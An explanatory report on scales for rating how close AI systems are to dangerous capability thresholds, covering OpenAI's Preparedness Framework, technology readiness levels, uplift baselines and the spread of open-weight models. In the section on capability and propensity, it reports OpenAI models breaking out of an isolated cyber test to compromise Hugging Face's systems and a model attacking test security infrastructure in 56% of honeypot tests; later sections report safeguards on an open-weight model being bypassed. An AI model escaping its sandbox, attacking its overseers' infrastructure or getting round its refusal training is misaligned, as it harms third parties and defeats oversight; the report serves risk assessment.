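# Scales for rating how close AI capabilities are to dangerous thresholds

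## What is rated, against which threshold, and on what kind of scale

AI capability scales rank what an AI system can do in fields where it could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making pathogens. Governments, AI companies and researchers use them to judge how close a system is to the point where ordinary precautions are no longer enough. A capability is something a system can do when someone makes a proper effort to get it to, whether or not it would do so in ordinary use. Each step on the scale is called a capability level and has a written description of what a system at that level can do. The threshold is the level at which the scale's maintainers consider the capability dangerous enough to require a predetermined response, usually stronger safeguards.

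On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software, and rated it "High" in cybersecurity, which no earlier OpenAI model had been. The rating comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. The framework has two thresholds, High and, above it, Critical. Roughly, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale.

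OpenAI's High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex was a decision to switch on a set of safeguards, made on evidence that the company knew to be incomplete. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached High, but treated it as High because it could not rule the level out. The model had passed all three of the tests that serve as warning signs, which OpenAI regards as necessary but not sufficient for High. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the rating as plain fact in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), writing that the model "hits 'high'".

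### Models, tools, users and whole technologies

Technology readiness levels, the 1-to-9 scale that NASA devised for the maturity of hardware, rate a technology, such as a type of sensor. When people use the scale for AI, the technology can be an entire field, such as machine translation. OpenAI instead rates particular models. A model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model and train it further.

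A rating seldom describes a model's weights alone. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them "with the right tools and access". This claim is about the weights combined with a command line, attack software and a program that feeds the results back to the model. Without these tools, the same weights can only produce text about hacking.

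In biology, OpenAI rates a model High if it gives "novices", people with basic technical training, meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. This threshold concerns a person using a model, so testing it properly requires people or a good stand-in for them. High in "AI self-improvement" is the broadest of the three because it concerns a whole workforce. The model's effect must equal that of giving every researcher at OpenAI a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The three High thresholds share a name and a set of rules, but nothing ensures that they represent equal amounts of capability, risk or anything else.

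### From a threat model to a test

Each threshold is based on a threat model, which describes who could cause which harm, by what steps, and what they would need. OpenAI's framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For cybersecurity, OpenAI reviewed past incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and working consistently enough to scale up or stay hidden.

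The company based its capability evaluations on those skills. These evaluations test what a system can do on defined tasks under controlled conditions. Professional-level contest puzzles test the first skill, attacks on a simulated network, known as a cyber range, test the second, and a set of real flaws in web applications tests the third. Each test is a proxy for the skill itself. The simulated network, for instance, had no defenders who might notice and remove the intruder.

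A poor result can mean that the model lacks the capability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the work of bringing it out, through prompting, tools or further training. OpenAI wants testers to use the strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If it plans to release the weights, it also wants them to train the model further. Even then, it regards the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because outsiders may later find better elicitation methods.

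GPT-5.2 Thinking, an earlier model, refused or deflected 30% of the questions on a test of hands-on biological knowledge, which made its score appear to dip. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it therefore cautiously assumes that the model could have answered the questions it refused, and counts each refusal as a success.

### Capability, propensity and risk

A refusal reflects what a model tends to do (its propensities) rather than what it can do (its capabilities). The two can move in opposite directions. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated cybersecurity test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then built a test with "honeypots", tasks so hard that a model might attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, without production safeguards,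 GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack that infrastructure in 56% of the tests, while Astra, the more capable model, never did.

That result comes from the developer's own test, and OpenAI later added a warning to Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. The case still shows that a capability level cannot replace a judgement of how a model will behave.

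A third thing a scale can rate is risk, meaning how likely a harm is and how large it would be. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) distinguishes whether a system can serve a given malicious purpose at all, how well it serves that purpose, and whether people in fact use it that way. The first two are largely about capability. The likelihood of misuse also depends on the skills, resources and intentions of the people who might try, which no test of the model can measure.

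CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, gives a clear example of high capability with low risk. A model may explain uranium enrichment very well, but it does not supply centrifuges or fissile material, so an ordinary person using it is still far from building a bomb. The risk is very different when a state with half a weapons programme already in place uses the same model, even though the model's capability has not changed.

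Safeguards also change the risk without changing the capability level. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, it announced in the same post that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm for release. These statements are compatible because the designation describes what the model can do, while the claim about risk depends on refusals, monitoring and restricted access. That claim is much more fragile than the designation. On the company's test of prompts built to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, leaving other safeguards to stop the rest. Monitoring and access restrictions also wouldn't apply to a stolen copy of the weights.

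According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company judges its protections against a model's capabilities and access together. During research, the models run in sealed environments with no live internet, and later stages rely on other layers of protection.

Companies sometimes use "capability" and "risk" interchangeably. In the card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI calls the same biology rating "High capability" in one place and "High risk" in another. Microsoft sorts capabilities into low, medium, high and critical "risk" levels, according to excerpts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further and lets developers include propensities and risk estimates in their tiers, so two developers can use "high" for different kinds of judgement.

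### Uplift depends on the baseline

Many thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something compared with a stated baseline without it. Researchers measure uplift by giving one group the model and another group something else, and the result depends heavily on what the second group gets.

In an invented example, 40 out of 100 novices write a workable laboratory protocol with a new model's help. The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so here they are 40/60, or about 0.67.

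| What the comparison group has | Successes out of 100 | Gain from the new model | Success rate multiplied by | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 2 | 38 points | 20 | 33 |
| A search engine | 10 | 30 points | 4 | 6 |
| An older model | 25 | 15 points | 1.6 | 2 |

The new model is the same in every row, but someone can correctly report a factor of 33 to alarm an audience or a factor of 1.6 to reassure it.

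CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Because this figure compares odds, the success rate with the model is less than 4.7 times as high. It would be about 34% if 10% succeed with the internet alone, and about 82% if 50% do. A large gain in writing protocols also does not necessarily carry over to laboratory work. A wet-lab trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing a multistage procedure, though a trial of that size could miss a modest effect and the models are now old.

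Developers use different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, for biology, and with its own researchers in 2024 for AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's baseline, as quoted by METR, excludes generative AI. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, developers also commonly compare a new model with an older one, and may clear the new model by showing that it is weaker than one already judged safe.

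An older model is a sensible baseline for measuring what a new release adds, but a poor one for tracking progress toward a threshold. If three successive releases each raise novices' success rate by ten percentage points, every increase looks modest even though the rate has risen from 10% to 40%. A fixed baseline shows the full increase, but it also credits the newest model with help that people could already get elsewhere.

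### Four kinds of scale

The psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed the usual division of scales in 1946. It has four types, which differ in how much information their numbers or labels carry. A nominal scale only sorts things into kinds. The kinds in OpenAI's framework are "biological and chemical", "cybersecurity" and "AI self-improvement", and none of them ranks above another.

An ordinal scale ranks categories without measuring the distance between them. For example, a four-star hotel ranks above a three-star one, but the ratings don't show whether the step from three to four stars is as big as the step from four to five.

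On an interval scale, all steps are the same size. In Celsius, for example, the rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals the rise from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero marks the freezing point of water, not an absence of heat. Kelvin is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero, so one temperature in kelvin can be twice another.

Earthquake magnitude is an interval scale, since a difference in magnitude has an exact meaning: each whole step multiplies the energy released by about 32. A magnitude 6 earthquake therefore releases over 30,000 times the energy of a magnitude 3. Most people expect each step to add a fixed amount instead, so they badly misjudge how much earthquakes differ. Seismologists can correct this error only because they know the formula that links magnitude to energy.

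Capability levels are ordinal, meaning that they have an order but no defined distance between them. Any renumbering that keeps the order is equally valid, so a conclusion that changes with the numbering is unsupported. For example, if one model is at levels 1 and 4 in two fields and another is at level 3 in both, their averages are 2.5 and 3, and the second model seems ahead. If the top level is numbered 10 instead of 4, the order stays the same, but the first model's average rises to 5.5 and it takes the lead.

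### One level below the threshold

The phrase "one level below the threshold" has the same defect, because it doesn't show how far below the threshold a model is. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* described GPT-5.2-Codex as "very capable" in cybersecurity but below High. OpenAI placed its immediate successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, at High, even though the two models performed almost equally on two of the three tests. They matched on the contest puzzles, and the newer model scored 90% against 87% on the web-application flaws. Yet GPT-5.2-Codex was given the same rating, below High, as the weakest chatbots OpenAI had made.

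The number of levels also depends on how the framework is written. OpenAI deleted its "low" and "medium" levels in April 2025 because they played no part in its operations. A model rated low went from two steps below High to one, although the model itself had not changed. High and Critical differ in kind as well as degree. OpenAI explained when it revised the framework that High covers capabilities that amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical covers those that open unprecedented routes. Critical has no upper limit. Astra is rated Critical, and so is GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model from November 2026 (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*), but the shared rating doesn't show which is the stronger attacker.

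The phrase also doesn't indicate how soon a model will reach the next threshold. In February 2026, OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High, one level below Critical, both in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical in cybersecurity for Astra. It confirmed that level on 1 September, less than seven months after the February ratings. The technology site Notebookcheck reported that Astra stayed at High in biology and chemistry.

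OpenAI has made at least one forecast of this kind that came true. In the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model rated below High, OpenAI expected its models to cross the cybersecurity threshold "in the near future", based on a trend of rapidly rising capability. Identifying a trend requires repeated measurements in the same units, which a rating of "below High" does not provide.

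## Technology readiness levels and their use for AI

Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, came up with technology readiness levels (TRLs) in 1974 as a way to decide when a new technology was mature enough to build into a spacecraft. The first formal definition, from 1989, had seven levels, and NASA extended it to nine in the 1990s. In 1995, NASA's John Mankins wrote fuller descriptions of the levels, which other agencies later adopted.

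The scale spread because unfinished technology makes projects riskier. In 1999 the audit office of the US Congress found that the Department of Defense adopted technologies at an earlier stage of development than private companies did, and recommended TRLs as a check. The department endorsed the scale in 2001, and the EU adopted it for its research funding in 2014.

### The nine levels

| TRL | What someone must have shown | Where |
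|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principles | On paper |
| 2 | A concept or possible application | On paper |
| 3 | The critical function works in principle | By analysis and experiment |
| 4 | A component or rough working model works | Laboratory |
| 5 | A component or rough working model works | Relevant environment |
| 6 | A prototype of the system or a subsystem works | Relevant environment |
| 7 | A prototype of the system works | Space |
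| 8 | The finished system has passed its tests and qualified for flight | Ground or space |
| 9 | The finished system has flown successful missions | Space, in actual use |

As the level rises, the tested object gets closer to the final product and the test conditions get closer to real use. A "relevant environment" reproduces the critical conditions of operation, such as the radiation or temperatures an instrument will face in orbit. TRLs are ordinal, so the steps aren't equally hard. Many technologies stall between 5 and 7, where testing under real conditions becomes expensive.

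### How assessors arrive at a level

The Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023) and a guide from GAO, the congressional audit office, set out the same five steps. The organisers plan the assessment and choose a team, identify the critical technologies, rate each one, write a report, and use its findings.

In 2013, NASA assessed fourteen instruments for three planned Earth-observation missions, as Leete, Romero and colleagues describe in *Technology Readiness Level Assessment Process as Applied to NASA Earth Science Missions*. Each instrument team divided its design into subsystems, the boxes within them, and single components such as a detector or a mirror. The team marked the parts that involved new technology and described the environment where the instrument would operate. A workbook listed questions for every readiness level, and a team could claim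 a level for a part only if it answered yes to all the questions for that level.

A panel of NASA engineers then met each team and recommended changes. The instruments' final ratings ranged from TRL 4 to TRL 7. NASA considers it good practice for a technology to reach TRL 6 by the preliminary design review, a checkpoint early in a mission's development.

Most teams explained their ratings in a presentation rather than citing test reports in the workbook. Leete and colleagues thought self-assessment followed by a small panel was adequate at this stage, but called for an independent assessment when an expensive mission depends on the result.

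A system's TRL cannot exceed that of its least mature part. It can be even lower, because parts that work well separately may fail together. For example, engineers may doubt that proven components will stay aligned with one another under extreme conditions.

### Mature technologies and mature organisations

TRLs are easy to confuse with capability maturity models, which rate organisations. In these models, "capability" means an organisation's ability to do its work predictably, not what a system can do. The best-known model, from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, has five levels, ranging from level 1, where success depends on the efforts of individuals, to level 5, where the organisation measures its own processes and keeps improving them.

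A rating of how well an organization is managed can differ widely from the TRL of its technology. A well-run company may have a technology that is still at TRL 2, while a disorganized criminal gang may use one at TRL 9. How carefully a developer manages its projects therefore does not show how close its models are to a dangerous capability.

### Why assessors disagree

NASA (2023) listed the scale's problems in slides about its reforms. Staff could interpret the definitions differently and had to look for them in several documents. Technologists overestimated readiness, while flight projects were too averse to risk. Ratings also varied between NASA's centres, and review boards' judgements varied between calls for proposals. NASA had published a best-practice guide in 2020–21 to address these problems.

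Other organisations have similar trouble. Engineering researchers interviewed 19 employees of seven organisations and identified 15 challenges in using TRLs, some of which concerned the validity of the ratings. Héder (2017), in *From NASA to EU*, traced how the scale became a tool of EU innovation policy and argued that it grew less concrete as it spread beyond space programmes. NASA's level 7 requires a demonstration in space, whereas the EU's requires one in an "operational environment", which each field has to define for itself.

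TRLs are also hard to apply to software. Most developers in NASA's 2013 exercise didn't accept the agency's software definitions as valid or useful. One team gave its flight software the lowest rating of any part of the instrument because nobody had started writing it, although it was simple and of a common kind. Such software mostly just needs someone to write it, whereas an unbuilt detector may turn out to be impossible to build. The panel found no case in which a separate TRL for software seemed meaningful.

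Kumari, Schiffner and Schmitz (2022), in *SMART*, object that a TRL shows only whether a technology can go into production, not how well it does its job. They consider this gap especially serious for software. A program can be in many more states than a mechanical device, so there are many more ways to provide the same function, and these can differ greatly in quality.

Few figures exist on how often assessors agree. The closest comparison, reported by Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) in *RAIL*, is between experts and an assistant built from language models. The assistant gave the same TRL as the experts for four of eight prototypes and came within one level on three more. Eight cases are too few to establish how accurate the assistant is, and they don't show how often two experts would agree with each other.

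Definitions can differ even within one field. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a 2026 review, rates a model tested on existing patient data as TRL 4. *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment*, another 2026 review, rates a model tested on clinical data as TRL 5. A reader comparing the two reviews' ratings could mistake this difference in definitions for a difference in progress.

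### Readiness levels for machine learning

Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues rewrote the scale for software that learns from data in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021). They thought NASA's full procedure was excessive for such projects, but had also seen teams rush models into products after testing them on a few datasets. Their version has ten levels and sets requirements for both the data and the software.

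| Level | Stage | Data | What the reviewers check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First principles | None required | Whether the ideas are mathematically sound |
| 1 | Goal-oriented research | A sample, real or synthetic | Rigour of the early experiments |
| 2 | Proof of principle | Public benchmarks or simulated data | Whether the results support the claims and others can reproduce them |
| 3 | System development | Mostly as at level 2 | Software practices and version control |
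| 4 | Proof of concept | Real data from the intended use | Practical value, data quality, privacy and security |
| 5 | Machine-learning "capability" | Mostly as at level 4, with more people using it | Completion of all research checks, and the draft product requirements |
| 6 | Application development | Data from new sources and inputs designed to cause errors | Code quality and legal compliance |
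| 7 | Integration | A fixed dataset for comparing successive versions | Data pipelines, tests and ethics |
| 8 | Flight-ready | Automatic logging of live data | Every technical and product requirement |
| 9 | Deployment | Continuous monitoring for changes in the data | Whether the system should return to an earlier level |

A project moves up only after passing a review. At level 0 the head of the research team is the only reviewer. Engineers join the panel at level 3, and by level 8 it represents everyone with a stake in the product. As in NASA's method, a system is rated at the level of its least mature part.

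A TRL Card records the project's data, assumptions, known problems and intended use. One sample card describes a tool for analysing images of brain tissue. The tool is only at level 4, even though it identifies the five main brain cancers with over 97% accuracy. That accuracy depends on the images coming from the same sensors as the training images, and the developers would have to retrain the model if the source changed.

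Projects can also move down, which Lavin and colleagues call a "switchback". At level 2, for instance, a team may move back because part of the work needs more basic research. At level 9, any change to a component of the deployed version requires a return to level 7 or lower. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) explain in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* that spacecraft engineers, by contrast, qualify a design once, however many units they build, as long as the design stays the same.

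This framework suits a product team better than an outsider who wants to judge danger. Assessors need internal documents that developers rarely publish. The levels also describe a product's progress from idea to intended use, but a general language model can reach the public with abilities that nobody planned or reviewed.

### Readiness against generality

*AI Watch Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Martinez-Plumed, Gomez Gutierrez and Hernandez-Orallo, 2020), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, focuses mainly on breadth. It plots AI technologies on charts with readiness on one axis and generality on the other. Generality has several layers, each covering a wider range of tasks or conditions than the one before.

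In an invented example, a program that translates weather bulletins between two languages might be at TRL 9, one that translates everyday text between major languages at TRL 7, and one that translates any text in any language at TRL 3. The chart shows these as points on a falling curve. A single TRL for "machine translation" would be ambiguous unless it specified how much the technology had to cover.

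Martinez-Plumed and colleagues found high readiness only among narrow technologies. That finding is out of date now that general-purpose chatbots are in everyday use, but the method still works. A chatbot may be at TRL 9 for answering customers' questions and much lower for giving reliable medical advice to any patient.

The charts also discourage assessors from reading too much into test scores. *Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels*, a later paper by the same researchers, stresses that a breakthrough or a good benchmark result does not translate directly into a technology ready for use.

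### Five conditions for military AI

An AI system can reach TRL 7 in a field demonstration and still fail when it meets something unlike its training data. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, therefore propose that armed forces check five further conditions before they deploy such a system:

- **Alignment:** the system acts in line with its commanders' goals, orders and ethical limits.
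- **Justified confidence:** tests under varied and difficult conditions support trust in it.
- **Governance:** someone is accountable for it, monitors it and can shut it down.
- **Data readiness:** the training and test data cover the situations that it will face.
- **Human readiness:** its operators have the training to use it and know its limits.

Each condition has a minimum standard that must be met separately, so excellent data can't make up for untrained operators. Browne and Bailey leave these standards largely undefined. They admit that deciding when a system is aligned enough is partly a value judgement, and that no amount of testing can provide complete assurance. An urgent need might justify deploying a system that falls short on one condition, provided commanders know about the shortfall.

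Ratings on the new scale can differ sharply from ordinary TRLs. Vasquez and colleagues summarise case studies, done for an earlier version of the framework, in which some commercial systems at TRL 9 reached only level 1.

These conditions describe readiness for a responsible user. A criminal needs no legal review and may not care whether a tool exceeds its instructions, as long as it does enough damage. A tool can therefore fail the governance gate completely and still be ready for misuse.

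### RAIL, an automatic classifier

Vasquez and colleagues tried to automate the rating of AI projects. Their classifier, RAIL, takes a written description of a project and assigns a level from 1 to 9. The scale combines elements of the machine-learning levels, the Joint Research Centre's work and an older method that rates data and algorithms separately. The level depends mainly on where the evidence comes from: a laboratory for levels 1 to 4, a relevant or simulated environment for 5 and 6, and real operation for 7 to 9.

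Several copies of a language model divide the work. One looks for the most advanced demonstration in the description and proposes a level, ℓ. Six others each look for one kind of weakness, in the definition of the task, access to data, data quality, the legality of using the data, expert knowledge or the algorithm. Each of the six returns a cap, *c*, which is 9 if the description reveals no weakness and 6 or 4 if it does, depending on severity. An ordinary program then calculates

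ℓ* = min(ℓ, c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄, c₅, c₆, ρ).

The last term, ρ, is 7 if the project belongs to a regulated field and the description mentions no certification, and 9 otherwise. A final copy of the model reviews the result and can lower it but not raise it. One thesis, on detecting tomatoes, earned a 5 for its experiments but received a 4 because the data-quality reviewer capped its score there after finding a passage saying that the classes in the real validation data were unbalanced.

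Vasquez and colleagues tested RAIL on ten master's and doctoral theses from one institution, using a single language model, Qwen3 32B. They compared RAIL with simpler methods, in which the same model read a version of the scale and chose a level in one step. They could not measure accuracy because no experts had rated the theses.

The choice of scale made a large difference. With the Joint Research Centre's version, the model rated nine of the ten theses higher than with the original TRLs, and two rose from 4 to 7. One thesis reached TRL 7 although its author had tried the algorithm on only a single physical object. On the Joint Research Centre's scale, RAIL and the one-step method gave eight theses the same rating, and RAIL rated the other two one level lower.

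Vasquez and colleagues also compare average levels, which range from 4.5 to 6.2. Because the levels are ordinal, the number of theses whose level changed is a safer guide than those averages. The researchers consider the high ratings inflated, which is plausible for student projects, but lower ratings are not necessarily more accurate. The test shows that the same model can rate the same work three levels apart when the wording of the scale changes.

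RAIL assigns the lower level when the evidence is ambiguous. This is prudent when deciding whether a medical tool is ready for patients, but the higher level is usually the cautious choice when deciding whether a model is dangerous, as in OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.3-Codex.

### One model at several levels

A hypothetical language model can illustrate how the ratings work for a harmful use. An assessor first rates it for writing phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords or opening infected files. The assessor rates the model together with an ordinary mail program, and a person chooses the targets.

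The model writes convincing emails in a laboratory test, which supports TRL 3 or 4. In a trial with a company's consent, the emails pass the usual spam filter and deceive some employees. This result supports TRL 7 because it shows a prototype working in its real environment. Investigators later find that criminals have used the model successfully for months, and the rating rises to TRL 9.

The assessor next rates the same model for running an intrusion unaided, from the first break-in to the theft of data. The technology now includes attack tools and software that feeds their results back to the model. The model can solve separate hacking exercises and has completed an attack on a simulated network without defenders, which supports TRL 4. It has failed on a cyber range with up-to-date machines and active defences, which is the relevant environment for TRL 5 and 6. Its rating for unaided intrusion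 therefore stays at 4, even if phishing is one of the steps.

Changing the amount of human help or the breadth of the task produces further ratings:

| Task | Best evidence of success | TRL |
|---|---|---|
| Writing phishing emails in English | Months of criminal use | 9 |
| Holding long phishing conversations in any language | Laboratory tests | 4 |
| Carrying out an intrusion while an expert chooses each step | A prototype attack on a defended cyber range | 6 |
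| Running a whole intrusion unaided | An undefended laboratory network | 4 |

Each TRL applies to a combination of model, tools, task and human help, so one model can have several. A rating that omits any of these can mislead. For example, a reader might take "TRL 9 for cyberattacks" to mean that the model can break into companies alone, or see "TRL 4" and overlook the model's usefulness to fraudsters.

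Ratings can also jump unexpectedly. An assessor could count the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as evidence for TRL 7, although nobody had planned it as a demonstration. A single incident would not show the reliable operation that TRL 9 requires.

### Readiness and harm

Critics can object that TRLs measure how finished a technology is, not how much harm it could do. A tool for designing pathogens could cause more alarm at TRL 4 than a spam filter does at TRL 9. A technology's potential harm doesn't grow as it moves up the scale, and two technologies at the same level can differ greatly in the harm they could do.

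This objection rules out using a TRL alone as a danger rating, but it has less force when a threat model specifies what to rate. If the model of a cyberattack includes stealing data from a defended network, an assessor can rate an AI system's readiness for that step. The threat model gives the size of the harm, and the TRL shows under what conditions anyone has demonstrated the step. Rating the specific step also guards against reading too much into a high score on hacking puzzles, which don't reproduce a defended network.

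A system with a low TRL can still be dangerous. NASA needs an instrument to work on its only launch, but an attacker who can easily retry may accept a tool that usually fails. TRL 9 also comes too late to serve as a warning. It requires successful use in the real world, so an AI system reaches it for a harmful task only after someone has used the system to cause the harm. A threshold meant to prevent the harm must therefore be set at a lower level, one that assessors can confirm in a laboratory or a realistic simulation.

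## Why copying changes what a readiness rating means

A readiness rating describes the best demonstration of a technology so far, but not how many people have it. This omission does little harm for hardware, because when a new type of aircraft reaches TRL 7, one or two prototypes exist, and other users must wait for a factory to build more. An AI model with the same rating is a file, and thousands of people could have it by the next day.

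The argument has four steps:

1. Someone has to build each further unit of a hardware technology, so years usually pass between a working prototype and wide use.
2. A copy of a model's weights costs almost nothing and works exactly as well as the original.
3. The delay between the first demonstration of an AI capability and its wide availability therefore doesn't depend on manufacture. It depends on whom the developer gives access to, how well it keeps the weights secret, and how quickly other developers can imitate the model.
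4. A readiness level that gives years of warning for hardware may give only months or days for AI.

As a rule of thumb, technologies that are easier to build spread faster. Hobbyists can assemble small drones from shop parts, so a new drone design may spread faster than a new fighter jet. But every drone still takes parts and labour to build.

The second step is easy to check with arithmetic. At one byte per parameter, a model with 1.05 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) takes up about 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. An internet connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second can transfer the file in 8,400 seconds, or about 2.3 hours. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives the size of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as about 1.56 terabytes, which would take about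 3.5 hours to transfer at the same speed.

### Access, secrecy and imitation

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattack tools from start to finish on its own. The company gave access only to selected organisations that defend important software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also had strong capabilities of this kind. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

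Secrecy matters because a thief who copies the weights doesn't have to wait for a release. Many companies' safety policies tie their thresholds to security levels devised by RAND, an American research institute. The third level should keep out hacking groups without state backing, and higher levels are meant to keep out states. Painter (2025) notes in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that experts disagree about whether a company can keep out a determined state at all, or for how long.

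Imitators can copy a capability without permission or a stolen file, either by developing similar methods themselves or by training a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Mint's *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* mentions complaints that Chinese companies distill American models.

The time it takes to copy a model varies widely. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, more than a year passed before an open-weight model matched GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open-weight model trained to reason at length, appeared only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, which introduced the approach.

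### After the release

A released AI model can become more capable than its rating indicates, even if the original file never changes, because users can add tools or train a copy further. This differs from a spacecraft design, which engineers qualify once.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has evidence of both effects. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the best supporting software raised models' average success rate on programming tasks by almost 40% at its peak in late 2024, though the advantage later shrank. The institute also found that smaller open models could rival larger, more expensive ones at persuasion after being trained for it.

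Further training can also produce large gains quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. In its announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai attributes every improvement to additional training of the same base model. Z.ai has more skill and computing power than most people who download its models, but anyone with the weights can attempt the same kind of training. A rating of an open-weight model is therefore a minimum that may soon be out of date.

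Released weights also cannot be recalled. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights. Users can often undo the training that makes an open-weight model refuse harmful requests. A developer that rates a closed model too low can still add safeguards when it discovers the mistake, but with an open-weight model it can only warn people.

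### What is still scarce

Someone who copies a model may not have the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 needs at least eight GB300s, expensive data-centre chips made by Nvidia. In a report, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, describes the model as open but not runnable by most people who hold it. Smaller models are easier to run but weaker. On a general index of AI ability that Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leading model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

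Someone without the chips can rent them, often cheaply. UK AISI estimated that one long attack on a simulated network using GLM-5.2 cost $46. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, with about $1,000 of computing, could use a published security fix to build a working attack on Firefox before users received the fix.

A shortage of chips therefore does more to limit how many copies can run at once than to stop one criminal from running a single copy. It also tends to be temporary. The *Open-weight models* page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year or less.

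People and targets are harder to copy. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model on a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed all the steps in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

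Some harms also require a laboratory, materials and manual skill. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, includes the argument that the practical barriers to biological and nuclear weapons are far higher than those to attacks on software. The copying argument is strongest for harms such as phishing, where nearly all the work takes place on a computer. It is weaker for pathogens, because a model's help with planning can spread overnight but the ability to do the laboratory work can't.

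Developers can also withhold their strongest models, which gives defenders time. Organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Developers of open-weight models sometimes wait too. Axios reported in August that Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 (*A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). RedMonk found that the delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights has generally grown, increasingly for commercial reasons.

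Withholding a model doesn't prevent others from developing the same capability. By late September, GLM-5.3's weights were public, and Fasano and colleagues could use simple techniques to bypass its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. How long restricting access delays others depends mainly on how far behind the best open-weight models are.

### How far open-weight models lag

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the world's leading models, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers identified the best open-weight model available. They then found the most recent date on which the world's leading model had not been significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

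This result depends on how "significantly better" is defined. The researchers recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of these recalculations. When they instead required its best estimated score to be higher than the older leader's, the lag grew to six months. The true lag could be longer still, since developers of closed models don't always release their best ones.

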